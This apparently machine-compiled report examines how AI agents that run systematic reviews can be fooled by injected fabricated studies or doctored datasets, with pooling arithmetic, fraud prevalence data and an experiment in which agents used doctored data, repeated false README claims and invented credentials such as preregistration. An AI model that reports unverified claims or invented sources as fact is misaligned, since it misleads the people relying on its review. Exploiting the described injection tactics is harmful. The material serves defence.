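# Robustness of AI-driven evidence synthesis to adversarially injected studies

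## What does an AI review agent do, and where can a false study enter?

Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining the studies on one question. Its best-known products are the systematic review, which follows search and selection rules set in advance, and the meta-analysis, which averages the numerical results of the studies a review has found. Clinical guidelines and education policy rely heavily on both. Both are built from primary studies, such as trials and surveys, which report their own data.

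Reviews are slow and expensive. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication across 195 completed reviews, and an estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs for a single review. Researchers have therefore built review agents, which are AI systems that search for, select, read, pool and summarise studies with little human help. Most run on large language models, with ordinary programs for the arithmetic. One agent, LUMEN, has a reported median cost of $22.65 per review.

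AI agents make reviews cheaper, but fewer people then read the studies that go into them. This gives anyone who wants a particular answer a chance to influence the review. An injected study is a wholly or partly fabricated study that an adversary places where a review agent can find it.

### The steps of a review

A review agent starts by searching for studies. It turns the review question into queries and sends them to databases such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It then collects candidate records, which at this stage are mostly titles and abstracts.

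The next step is screening, for which reviewers write down beforehand what counts as evidence, usually in terms of population, intervention or exposure, comparison and outcome. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review of whether patients who have recovered from major depression relapse less often if they stay on antidepressants. A trial of the same drugs in patients who are still depressed is on topic but doesn't meet the population rule. Agents apply such rules by reading the text. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two language models screen every record separately. A paper goes on to full-text reading only if both accept its title and abstract, and a third model settles any disagreement about the full text.

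The agent then extracts numbers from each accepted study. For a yes-or-no outcome, it needs the number of events and people in each group; for a measured outcome, it needs each group's mean, standard deviation and size. One trial may appear in several reports and contain dozens of results, so finding the right number is often harder than reading it. MetaRigor stores the source location and the text found there for every number it adopts. A human can use this record to confirm that the agent did not make the number up, but not that the study is genuine, because the numbers in a fabricated paper also appear in its text.

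The agent then appraises the studies. For randomised trials, the usual tool is RoB 2, a risk-of-bias questionnaire from Cochrane, whose handbook sets the norm for medical reviews. A separate rating, usually under a scheme called GRADE, covers the certainty of the whole body of evidence. Much of the information available to the agent for appraisal is the paper's own account of its methods. Finally, a program pools the results and a language model writes the report.

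### How well current agents do it

otto-SR, a system from the University of Toronto, has some of the strongest published results. Its validation study, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, used 32,357 citations from five finished reviews. otto-SR included 96.7% of the papers that the original reviewers had included (sensitivity) and excluded 97.9% of those they had excluded (specificity). Graduate-level human researchers scored 81.7% and 98.1% on the same task. otto-SR also extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. The team then used it to redo and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, and it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. After two people had checked the output, the new pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. In a conference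 abstract with the same title, Cao (2026) reports that the whole job, covering 146,276 citations, took two days and would have taken about 12 work-years by hand.

These scores may be too high. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 such evaluations, covering 440 tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the evaluators did not report locking the test set before they tuned their prompts, so an early look at the answers may have inflated the results. However, UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists GPT-4.1, now an old model, among those that otto-SR uses, and newer models may do better.

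A screener with higher sensitivity should also admit well-made forgeries more reliably, because a forged study that meets every criterion on its face qualifies as eligible. Specificity doesn't measure how often a screener would stop such a forgery, because it is calculated from honest papers that are off-topic.

*MetaSyn*, by Xie, Su and colleagues, sets agents a larger task, in which they must find the studies, choose among them and write up the answer. It contains 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals and a shared corpus of 140,585 articles, and the test uses 86 of the meta-analyses. The best search method placed 91.7% of the right studies among its top 200 candidates, but no system named more than 51.2% of them in its final report. The direction of the conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) matched the published review in only 51% to 62% of cases. Search was not the main obstacle,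 since GPT-5.4's reports listed only 48.0% of the correct studies even when it was given those studies and nothing else. A workflow with an explicit screening step accepted 49.0% of the right studies it had retrieved, far below otto-SR's sensitivity. The two evaluations differ in models, prompts, material and scoring, so neither figure establishes how well review agents screen in general.

An adversary's false study makes up a larger share of the evidence when the final list is short. In the same test, two general research agents, GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research, named on average 5.5 and 4.5 articles per question, while the reference sets averaged 19.5. One false study is a fifth of the evidence in a list of five, but only a twentieth in a list of twenty.

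A complete run of another system shows how easily the choice of studies can matter. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked their agent whether messages written by language models persuade people better than human-written ones. It retrieved 28 records and kept 8 studies, including 5 of the 7 in a published human meta-analysis. Its pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the human reviewers had found 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results similar because earlier work on reanalyses tolerated differences up to 0.20. That seems generous, because a reader who wants to know whether there is any effect would reach a different conclusion from each.

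Three of the agent's eight studies were absent from the human review. One was a preprint on ResearchGate, a site where researchers post their own papers, which the human reviewers had not searched. Another was ineligible because it measured which messages people preferred. Taherinezhad and colleagues suspect that the agent included it because of the paper's many mentions of persuasion. Nothing suggests fraud in either case, but a forger could also post a paper on an open upload site and write it to sound eligible.

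The evidence is more direct at the write-up stage. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave language models from 2025 the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses and asked for the conclusion. The best score was 3.17 out of 5, from a panel of AI judges that the team had checked against human experts. The team then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models wrote up the reversed claims as a coherent false conclusion and scored about 1, which is worse than when they had only the review's title. Their background medical knowledge did not stop them from repeating what they read. However, the test was harsh because no unaltered abstract remained to contradict the false ones, so it does not show what the models would do if one study in twelve were false.

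Later steps do not reliably correct errors made in earlier ones. Xie, Li and colleagues traced the outputs of three systems and found that a mismatched result at extraction could alter the statistical inputs, misdirect the appraisal and carry through to the final report. On seven complete cases, MetaRigor reached 77% on the F1 score, which combines the share of correct results a system finds with the share of its results that are correct.

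Systems vary in how much human oversight they require. Meta-pipe requires a person's decision at five points, and PARIS at three: the inclusion of borderline papers, the adequacy of the collection, and the outline of the text. A forgery that cleanly fits the criteria would not be borderline, so the first of these checks would not help against it. Cruz and colleagues audited two runs of their own system and found checkpoint decisions that were unrecorded or delegated.

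### How pooling turns studies into one number

Each study *i* supplies an effect estimate, Yᵢ, such as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients. It also supplies a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the study's true effect because of chance in who took part. The variance, vᵢ, is the square of the standard error. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2010) gives the variance of a simple average as v = σ²/n, where σ² measures how much individuals differ and n is the number of participants, so larger studies have smaller variances.

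The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the studies' estimates. In the fixed-effect method each study gets its inverse-variance weight:

wᵢ = 1/vᵢ

M = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The standard error of M is 1/√(Σwᵢ), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of M. The weights wᵢ make the pooled estimate as precise as possible, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. The usual justification for the interval is that all the studies estimate the same true effect.

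Often they do not. Patients, doses and settings differ, and the true effect may differ with them. Heterogeneity, written τ² (tau squared), is the variance of the true effects between studies, over and above sampling error. The random-effects method adds it to every study's own variance:

wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

The formula for the average stays the same, but M now estimates the mean of a distribution of true effects. Because τ² is the same for every study, it makes the weights more equal, which gives small studies more influence and large ones less.

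Reviewers have to estimate τ² from the studies themselves. The simplest recipe, by DerSimonian and Laird, first computes Q = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − M)² with the fixed-effect weights and mean. If chance alone separated k studies, Q would come to k − 1 on average, and the excess gives

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ),

or zero if the excess is negative. Cochrane's software now uses a different method by default, restricted maximum likelihood, though the choice seldom changes the pooled effect much.

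This example uses eight hypothetical trials of a treatment, none of them fraudulent. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the treatment. Trials A to D are large, and trials E to H are small.

| Trial | Effect estimate | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 (20%) | 49 (18%) |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 (20%) | 49 (18%) |
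| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 (20%) | 49 (18%) |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 100 (20%) | 49 (18%) |
| E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25 (5%) | 20 (7%) |
| F | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 (5%) | 20 (7%) |
| G | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 (5%) | 20 (7%) |
| H | 0.70 | 0.20 | 25 (5%) | 20 (7%) |

The fixed-effect mean is 140/500 = 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.37. Q is 11.3, compared with about 7 expected by chance, so τ² = 4.3/415, or 0.0104. The random-effects mean is 0.29, with a wider interval from 0.18 to 0.41. It is slightly higher because the random-effects method gives more weight to the small trials, which show larger effects in this example. Deeks and colleagues warn that in real reviews, if small studies exaggerate the effect, the random-effects method makes the exaggeration worse.

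Every input to these formulas comes from the studies' own reports. An honest trial's standard error depends on how many people took part, but the adversary chooses the standard error of an injected study. Since v = σ²/n, an adversary who reports four times as many participants halves the standard error and quadruples the fixed-effect weight, without having to recruit anyone. The forged result also enters Q, so it can shift τ² and therefore the random-effects weight of every honest study in the pool.

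### What the adversary can and cannot do

A claim that a method is safe means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do. Here the adversary can add up to m studies to the honest ones, where m is the injection budget. For each added study, the adversary chooses the estimate, the claimed standard error, the text, the metadata (title, authors, keywords, registration details) and the date it appears. The adversary cannot change the agent's instructions, tools or underlying model, and the person who runs the agent is honest.

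*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studies an outsider of this kind who works with datasets. The adversary doctors a copy of an open dataset, uploads it with a misleading description to a platform such as GitHub or the Open Science Framework, and waits for agents to retrieve it. The original dataset stays in place, and the doctored copy is what this report calls an injected study.

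Each of these freedoms affects a particular step. Metadata affects whether a search finds the study. Many reviewers register their plans publicly before they begin, so an adversary can often read the eligibility rules and write the study to meet them. A methods section that describes flawless randomisation makes a good appraisal more likely. The estimate and claimed standard error enter the pooling formula, and the abstract can influence the write-up. Timing matters most for "living" reviews, which add new studies as they appear and which Taherinezhad and colleagues see as a natural use for their system. The text might also contain hidden commands to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, but a false study can mislead through its ordinary content alone. Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about how much the adversary knows about the honest studies and the defence.

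An injected study differs from a hallucinated reference, which is a language model's citation of a document that doesn't exist. Cruz and colleagues cite results from a test in which researchers asked older chatbots to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published reviews. GPT-4 made up 28.6% of the references it returned, and Google's Bard made up 91.4%. Looking up a hallucinated reference is usually enough to expose it, but an injected study passes this check because the paper or dataset exists.

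Publication bias is a different problem from adversarial injection. Journals and authors favour positive findings, so honest null results go unpublished. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) measures the distortion as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true. For psychology, these shares are roughly 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56, even though every paper may report real data. Publication bias skews a whole literature towards positive results, whereas an adversary adds a few studies with whatever numbers suit their aim, which may be to hide a real effect.

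Injection also leaves the honest studies in place. Alteration changes an honest study's data or text, and removal takes the study out of the pool. Altering a study amounts to removing it and injecting another. With the eight trials above, one injection leaves eight honest results and one false result, while one alteration leaves seven honest results and one false result.

An adversary who can only add studies may still cause honest ones to be excluded. Some of the agents that Gyevnár and colleagues tested retrieved both the original dataset and the doctored copy, then questioned the methods of the original. The workflows in *MetaSyn* were limited to 200 articles per question, so a false study that ranks high enough can push an honest one off the list. A forged follow-up report that names a real trial might have a similar effect in a system like MetaRigor, which groups reports by trial and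 leaves a result unresolved when its sources conflict. A cluster of false studies that agree with one another can also make an honest study look like the outlier. A guarantee against m additions to a fixed set of honest studies therefore applies only from the pooling step onward, and does not cover honest studies already displaced during search, screening or extraction.

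## How many false studies are in the literature, and how much do they change pooled results?

False studies distorted reviews long before AI agents began writing reviews. Past cases give a rough idea of the contamination fraction ε, the share of studies in a pool that are false. Most of the evidence concerns what Cochrane calls problematic studies. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024) defines a problematic study as one that raises "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether or not a journal has retracted it. The term covers serious error as well as fraud. Most of the people behind such studies probably wanted to get published rather than to steer a review toward a particular answer.

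### Removing retracted trials from published meta-analyses

VITALITY Study I (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*) measured how removing retracted trials changes published results. The team used Retraction Watch, a public database of retracted papers, to find 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for papers citing those trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them, in 4,095 meta-analyses. They reproduced the original result to within about 0.01 for 3,902 of these meta-analyses, then removed the retracted trials and reran each analysis with the same settings.

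The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, changed in size by more than half in 15.7%, and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Direction and significance both stayed the same in about four-fifths. These percentages allow for the fact that a single trial or review can account for many meta-analyses.

A typical affected meta-analysis contained one retracted trial. The median share of retracted trials was 16.7% (interquartile range 9.1% to 33.3%). In 5% of these meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial. The odds that the pooled result changed direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 studies as in those with 20 or more.

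False data may not have caused all of these changes. Deleting any trial removes participants, so a borderline result can lose its significance even if the deleted trial's data were genuine. The study did not check how often this happens by deleting genuine trials of similar size. The rates were also nearly the same whether or not the retraction involved a problem with the data (8.5% and 8.0% for changes of direction). Some of the changes are therefore probably due to losing a sixth of the trials, whether or not their data were false. However, an adversary would choose numbers to move a given pooled estimate as far as possible, and few of the people behind these trials can have done that.

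One example from Xu and colleagues compares two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of mature follicles they produce. The pooled difference across all four trials was −0.40 follicles (95% confidence interval −1.68 to 0.89). Without the one retracted trial, it was 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23). A fifth of a follicle may not matter to patients, but including the retracted trial hid a difference that was consistent across the other three. Its result probably differed so much from theirs that it raised the estimate of heterogeneity and widened the interval. An adversary could inject a false study to hide a real effect in the same way.

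The errors also reached clinical guidelines, though their effect there is harder to determine. Xu and colleagues counted a meta-analysis as substantially affected if its direction reversed and the result was statistically significant before or after the reversal. They found 218 such meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews. These documents did not necessarily give wrong advice, because a guideline can draw on a review without using the affected result. For example, one affected result concerned two drugs for nausea after surgery. The risk ratio was 1.36 with 19 trials and 0.94 with the three that journals had not retracted. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that result.

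Of the 847 reviews, 38% appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. *Assessing the Integrity of Clinical Trials Included in Evidence Syntheses* (Núñez-Núñez, Cano-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 5% of reviews and guidelines are corrected or withdrawn after a trial they rely on is retracted.

### Ivermectin, mannitol and starch

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several systematic reviews concluded that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, reduced deaths from the disease. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool led one of them. An editor who handled Hill's meta-analysis wrote in a blog post on the *New England Journal of Medicine* site (NEJM, 2022) that trial authors had repeatedly assured Hill their data were sound.

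Epidemiologists and reporters then obtained the raw data from an influential trial by Elgazzar and colleagues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*, some patients appeared to have died before the trial began, and others came in repeating groups of four, as if someone had copied and pasted the same four people. Hill offered to retract the meta-analysis and published a new one, which sorted the trials by quality and used raw data where possible.

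That reanalysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), reports risk ratios, meaning the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. The potentially fraudulent trial had a risk ratio of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35), or 92% fewer deaths. The trials at low risk of bias had a pooled risk ratio of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66), which is compatible with no effect. The significant survival benefit in the full pool depended largely on poor-quality studies, which included both the potentially fraudulent trial and other trials with weak methods.

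A rough calculation from the two published figures isolates the one suspect trial. Adding it to the low-risk trials, using inverse-variance weights on the log risk ratios, moves the pooled risk ratio from 0.96 to about 0.70. The apparent effect changes from almost no reduction in deaths to a reduction of about 30%, although the suspect trial has only about an eighth of the weight. A later meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ivermectin for treatment of COVID-19*, concluded that ivermectin does not reduce mortality.

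Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist who helped investigate suspect ivermectin trials, told ScienceAlert that quite a few potentially or definitely fraudulent studies had entered dozens of meta-analyses. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) found only four trials to pool on whether the drug prevents infection and rated one of them potentially fraudulent, so ε is 25%. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that risk-of-bias tools miss many suspect trials because the papers describe sound methods.

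In two older cases, a review included several doubtful trials. Roberts and Ker (2016), in *Cochrane*, describe a Cochrane review which had found that high doses of mannitol, a drug that reduces brain swelling, prevented deaths after head injury. The reviewers rewrote it after an investigation could not confirm that three of the trials had taken place. The other review covered hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid given to critically ill patients to restore blood volume. Its conclusions changed in important ways once the reviewers excluded seven trials by a single investigator, whose other research had been retracted for misconduct.

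Serial fabricators often work on a single topic, so the same reviews tend to include several of their trials. Núñez-Núñez and colleagues describe an assessment of 32 evidence syntheses that had used trials from one such group. The assessors judged that 13 would have reached different conclusions without those trials. For another group of retracted trials, the count was 2 of 14 syntheses. A method that can withstand only one false study would not have protected the reviews of mannitol or starch.

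### Why prevalence estimates differ so much

Estimates of how common false studies are range from 0.15% to 45%. The estimates differ in what was counted, where it was counted and how closely the data were examined.

The lowest figure comes from Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*. Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship of them. Tang and Cai checked the references of 200,000 life-science systematic reviews, published between 2013 and 2024, against a list of 10,409 retracted paper-mill articles. They then read the matching reviews and found that 299, or 0.15% of the 200,000, had used a retracted article as evidence. This is a share of reviews rather than studies, and it covers only fakes already retracted and attributed to a paper mill. The yearly number of affected reviews rose from 1 in 2015 to 105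 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, perhaps because journals had not yet retracted the newest fakes.

Zaw, Heathers and Meyerowitz-Katz (2026), in *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, searched 9,323 Cochrane reviews for authors instead of articles, using 281 names that each had at least 24 entries in the Retraction Watch database. They found 32 reviews (0.3%) that included work by these authors and another 49 that only cited it. Only six of the 32 had a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the pooling without the doubtful studies. Zaw and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they left out less notorious authors. However, mistaken matches could have inflated the figures, since many of the names are common, such as Wei Li and Yan Wang, although the team cross-checked similar names.

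The rates are far higher when someone inspects the trials themselves. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He reported false data in 14% of them (Carlisle 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). He called 8% "zombies" because their flaws were so serious that he thought a journal would have retracted them after publication. Among the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of every participant's data, 44% had false data and 26% were zombies, compared with 2% and 1% of the other 373 trials.

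Neither 44% nor 2% is a good estimate for trials in general. Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, and from 2019 requested them routinely from seven countries that submitted many trials, so the 153 were not a random sample. The 2% is probably too low, because false data are hard to detect from a paper's summary tables. Carlisle also ran a statistical test on the participants' characteristics at the start of each trial, and found nothing very unusual in 84% of the trials with false data. "False data" included wrong calculations, and one person judged which trials were zombies. The audit covered submissions rather than published papers, though about a third of the trials with false data were later published, usually in a different journal.

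Published trials in women's health give similar figures. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a team that applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth. The team judged that 95 trials (25%) should be excluded, and excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions of six reviews. A team preparing a guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of the eligible trials on similar grounds. An honest but badly documented trial can also fail a checklist, so these figures may overstate the share of false trials.

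### Why retraction counts are a lower bound

Retraction counts include a false study only after someone notices it, an investigation follows and the journal retracts it. In the VITALITY data, the median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the retractions took more than seven years. A living review adds the newest studies first, and these have had the least time to be retracted. Retraction counts can also overstate the number of false studies, because some retracted papers contain no false data. Xu and colleagues found a data problem behind only 71% of the retractions.

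Most paper-mill articles may never be retracted. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compiled a list of suspected paper-mill articles from several expert collections. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 articles traceable in a large index of publications. Richardson and colleagues estimate from current trends that only about 25% will ever be retracted. If reviewers use unretracted paper-mill articles as often as retracted ones, Tang and Cai's 0.15% would become roughly 0.6%, which still excludes fakes that nobody suspects.

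The number of suspected articles has also grown quickly, doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions have doubled every 3.3 years and scientific papers as a whole every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of this growth may come from people looking harder for such articles. Language models could speed up the growth. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that paper mills and text-generating AI are together driving the cost of one more fraudulent paper towards zero, while peer review remains expensive.

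### What an average rate means for a targeted question

The amount of fraud varies even between closely related topics. Richardson and colleagues compared areas of RNA biology with similar correction rates, between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers. The retraction rate was about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but peaked at around 4% for work on microRNAs and cancer.

A deliberate attack makes the average even less useful. If 1% of all studies were false and scattered at random, a review of eight studies would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one false study and a 0.3% chance of containing two or more. But someone who wants to change the answer to one question will aim every false study at it, and can pay to have them published. Richardson and colleagues describe a business, ARDA, that guarantees publication in the journals on its list, which had grown to 86 titles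 by March 2024. When an index dropped some of those journals, ARDA replaced them.

For a targeted question, ε depends on how many false studies the adversary gets into the pool and how many honest ones are already there:

| False studies added | 5 honest studies | 8 honest studies | 20 honest studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 38% | 27% | 13% |

The middle column corresponds to the eight hypothetical trials introduced earlier. Most values in the first two columns fall between 9% and 33%, the range that Xu and colleagues found in half of the affected meta-analyses. A defence for small reviews should therefore work for ε up to about a third. The share can be much higher when one source supplies most of the evidence, as in the review of nausea drugs, where 16 of the 19 trials were later retracted.

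## Do current AI agents notice fabricated evidence?

Review agents seldom recognise a false study and leave it out unprompted. In the most relevant experiment, by Gyevnár and colleagues, three commercial agents flagged a problem with doctored data in 6.0% of runs. Explicit checks on where the data came from made detection far more common, though the experiment did not test data doctored to pass those checks.

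### An experiment with doctored datasets

Gyevnár and colleagues chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, the effect of generative AI on people's motivation, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, and the safety of self-driving cars in California. For each topic, they made two doctored versions of a real dataset that pushed the conclusion in opposite directions. Every version came with a misleading README file describing the data.

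The team uploaded one version at a time to GitHub, Kaggle, Hugging Face or the Open Science Framework. They kept the uploads private to avoid misleading the public, and gave the agents a search tool that listed these alongside the public datasets. One author doctored the data, and another independently wrote the research prompts, none of which mentioned a particular dataset. The "minimal" prompts were each one neutral sentence, the "targeted" prompts added some direction, and the "critical" prompts asked for a critical analysis.

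The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent ran five times on every combination of topic, version and prompt, for a total of 450 runs. Another language model scored the results, and its scores agreed well with those of a human who checked a tenth of the results.

A run counted as a full success for the adversary if false statistics or a false conclusion reached the agent's findings without a caveat. It counted as a partial success if the agent raised a caveat, or noticed something wrong but attributed it to honest error.

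### How far the false data got

The agents downloaded the doctored dataset in 84.22% of runs. The adversary succeeded fully in 49.56% of runs and partially in another 9.78%. Agents flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs (6.0%), but they blamed a mistake in method or reporting in 23 of these and identified deliberate manipulation in only four. They flagged problems only slightly more often in the runs in which they downloaded the doctored data (7.12%).

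Agents drew a false conclusion in 61.33% of runs with the minimal prompts, but in only 26.67% with the critical prompts. The targeted and critical prompts did not make agents much better at spotting manipulation, though. Agents flagged a problem in 3.33% of runs with the minimal prompts, 8.67% with the targeted prompts and 6.0% with the critical prompts, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

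Most of the improvement came after agents had downloaded the doctored data. Among runs with a download, the share that ended in a false conclusion fell from about 68% with the minimal prompts to 35% with the critical ones, often because the agent judged the data unsuitable for the more demanding analysis that the prompt requested. An adversary could probably avoid this by making the dataset look suitable for such an analysis. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents not downloading the data, because some searches were so broad that they buried it among other results and others were so narrow that they missed it. But downloads fell only from 90.67% of runs with the minimal prompts to 76.67% with the critical ones.

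The three agents differed considerably:

| Agent | Full success for the adversary | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Codex did best on both measures, but no combination of agent and prompt had a detection rate above 14%.

Full success also varied by topic, from 35.56% for self-driving cars to 68.89% for AI and motivation. Two of the three prompts about cars warned that the accident records were hard to compare, which may have made the agents more careful. The effect of AI on motivation is a newer question, so the models probably had weaker priors about the answer. The direction of the fabrication made no measurable difference. Versions that exaggerated the genuine finding fully or partially succeeded in 58.22% of runs, and versions that contradicted it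 in 60.44%.

### Invented studies in a hiring meta-analysis

Of the five topics, hiring is the closest to evidence synthesis because its dataset comes from a meta-analysis. Each row represents a publication on hiring discrimination. The outcome is the callback gap, the difference between how often employers respond to majority and to minority applicants. The genuine data end in 2021 and show no significant change in the gap in recent years.

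The doctored copies of the dataset included extra rows for made-up studies from after 2021. The gap widened steadily in one copy and narrowed in the other. The minimal prompt was to research "the recent state of discrimination in workplace hiring", so the false rows appeared to supply the recent evidence that the genuine dataset lacked.

The genuine dataset has no rows after 2021, so the invented studies determined the trend from then on without having to outweigh any genuine ones. The contamination fraction could be small across the whole dataset and still be 100% for the years that decided the answer. The same could happen with any question that only a few studies address, such as a new drug's effect in children.

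Unlike a forged paper, the invented studies existed only as rows in a table, so an agent that looked up their publications would have found nothing. Even so, hiring was not one of the two topics that Gyevnár and colleagues found hardest to attack. A review agent that takes its data from an earlier meta-analysis should check that the listed studies exist and compare at least some of the numbers with the original papers.

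### Agents that doubted the genuine data

The agents that found both copies of a dataset and criticised the original seem to have taken their objections from claims in the README files that the genuine data had methodological flaws. The AI and motivation README criticised the original study's methods and described improvements that nobody had made. Agents repeated such criticisms without establishing that they were true.

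Agents also invented credentials for the false data. One described a doctored dataset as preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan before collecting data, although this was not in the README. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited the doctored copy, when the paper cited only the original. Agents often explained surprising false results by combining real literature with claims from the README, which would make it hard for a reader to trace the error to its source. Gyevnár and colleagues describe these cases from the agents' logs but do not count them, so it is unclear how common they were.

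A wider search does not necessarily correct the error, because the agent may find the honest evidence and still prefer the false evidence.

### A scientist persona and a provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 trials to test two defences, using only the minimal prompts. The first defence was a scientist persona, a standing instruction to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second added a provenance audit, in which the agent made five checks on each dataset:

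- whether credible publications use it
- whether downloads, stars and citations suggest that other people trust it
- whether simple statistics reveal anomalies, such as impossible values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same topic
- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose

The agent then combined the five results into one risk rating.

| Outcome | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
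|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the doctored data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Full or partial success for the adversary | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona alone, the adversary still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. With the audit, it never fully succeeded in 150 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Agents also identified deliberate manipulation in 58.67% of runs with the audit, compared with 14.0% with the persona alone.

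Agents still used the false data in 40.0% of the audited runs, and in 8.67% they included false results in their findings with a caveat. A caveat helps a person who reads the whole report, but it doesn't change the pooled estimate if the study stays in the calculation. A review agent would need a rule to exclude any study that fails the audit, or at least to run a second analysis without it.

The auditing agent wrongly advised against using genuine data in three runs (2.0%). Each time, it gave too much weight to real statistical anomalies in the data when it combined the checks. A review agent might audit dozens of studies for each question, so even a low error rate per study would sometimes lead a review to exclude a genuine study.

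Gyevnár and colleagues also analysed which checks best predicted a high-risk rating. The odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of that rating multiplied as a check's result worsened, was about 648 for disagreement with other datasets, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for a lack of credible publications and 30 for weak signs of use. The explicit question about manipulation was a weaker predictor, although it may have led agents to consider manipulation in the first place.

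These ratios show how the agents weighed the checks, not necessarily which checks best distinguish forged data from genuine data. The agents derived the final rating from the same five results, so a strong relationship was almost inevitable. Estimates this large from 150 runs are also likely to be imprecise.

The strongest predictor also depends on having other data for comparison. An agent could hardly compare the invented hiring studies with genuine ones from the same years unless it found newer data elsewhere. An adversary can easily make a dataset look popular on three of the four platforms, which count downloads by the dataset's owner, and a careful forger would avoid impossible values. The audit's success rate is probably a best case, because the doctored datasets were not designed to pass it.

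The three agents missed different cases of manipulation, so flagging a dataset when any one of them gave a warning raised detection from 8% to 20% without a defence, from about 31% to 72% with the persona, and from about 77% to 96% with the audit. This rule would also combine the agents' false alarms, so it would probably reject more genuine data.

The results may not carry over directly to medical reviews. All the datasets were tables, and the topics were social questions on which researchers often disagree. False medical data may conflict more clearly with a model's training data, although specialised data could also be harder to check. The task was open-ended research rather than a systematic review with eligibility rules, and the false evidence came as datasets rather than papers.

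### Fabricated papers

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a well-known test in which Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", an eye condition they linked to computer screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two fabricated preprints about it. The preprints contained obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

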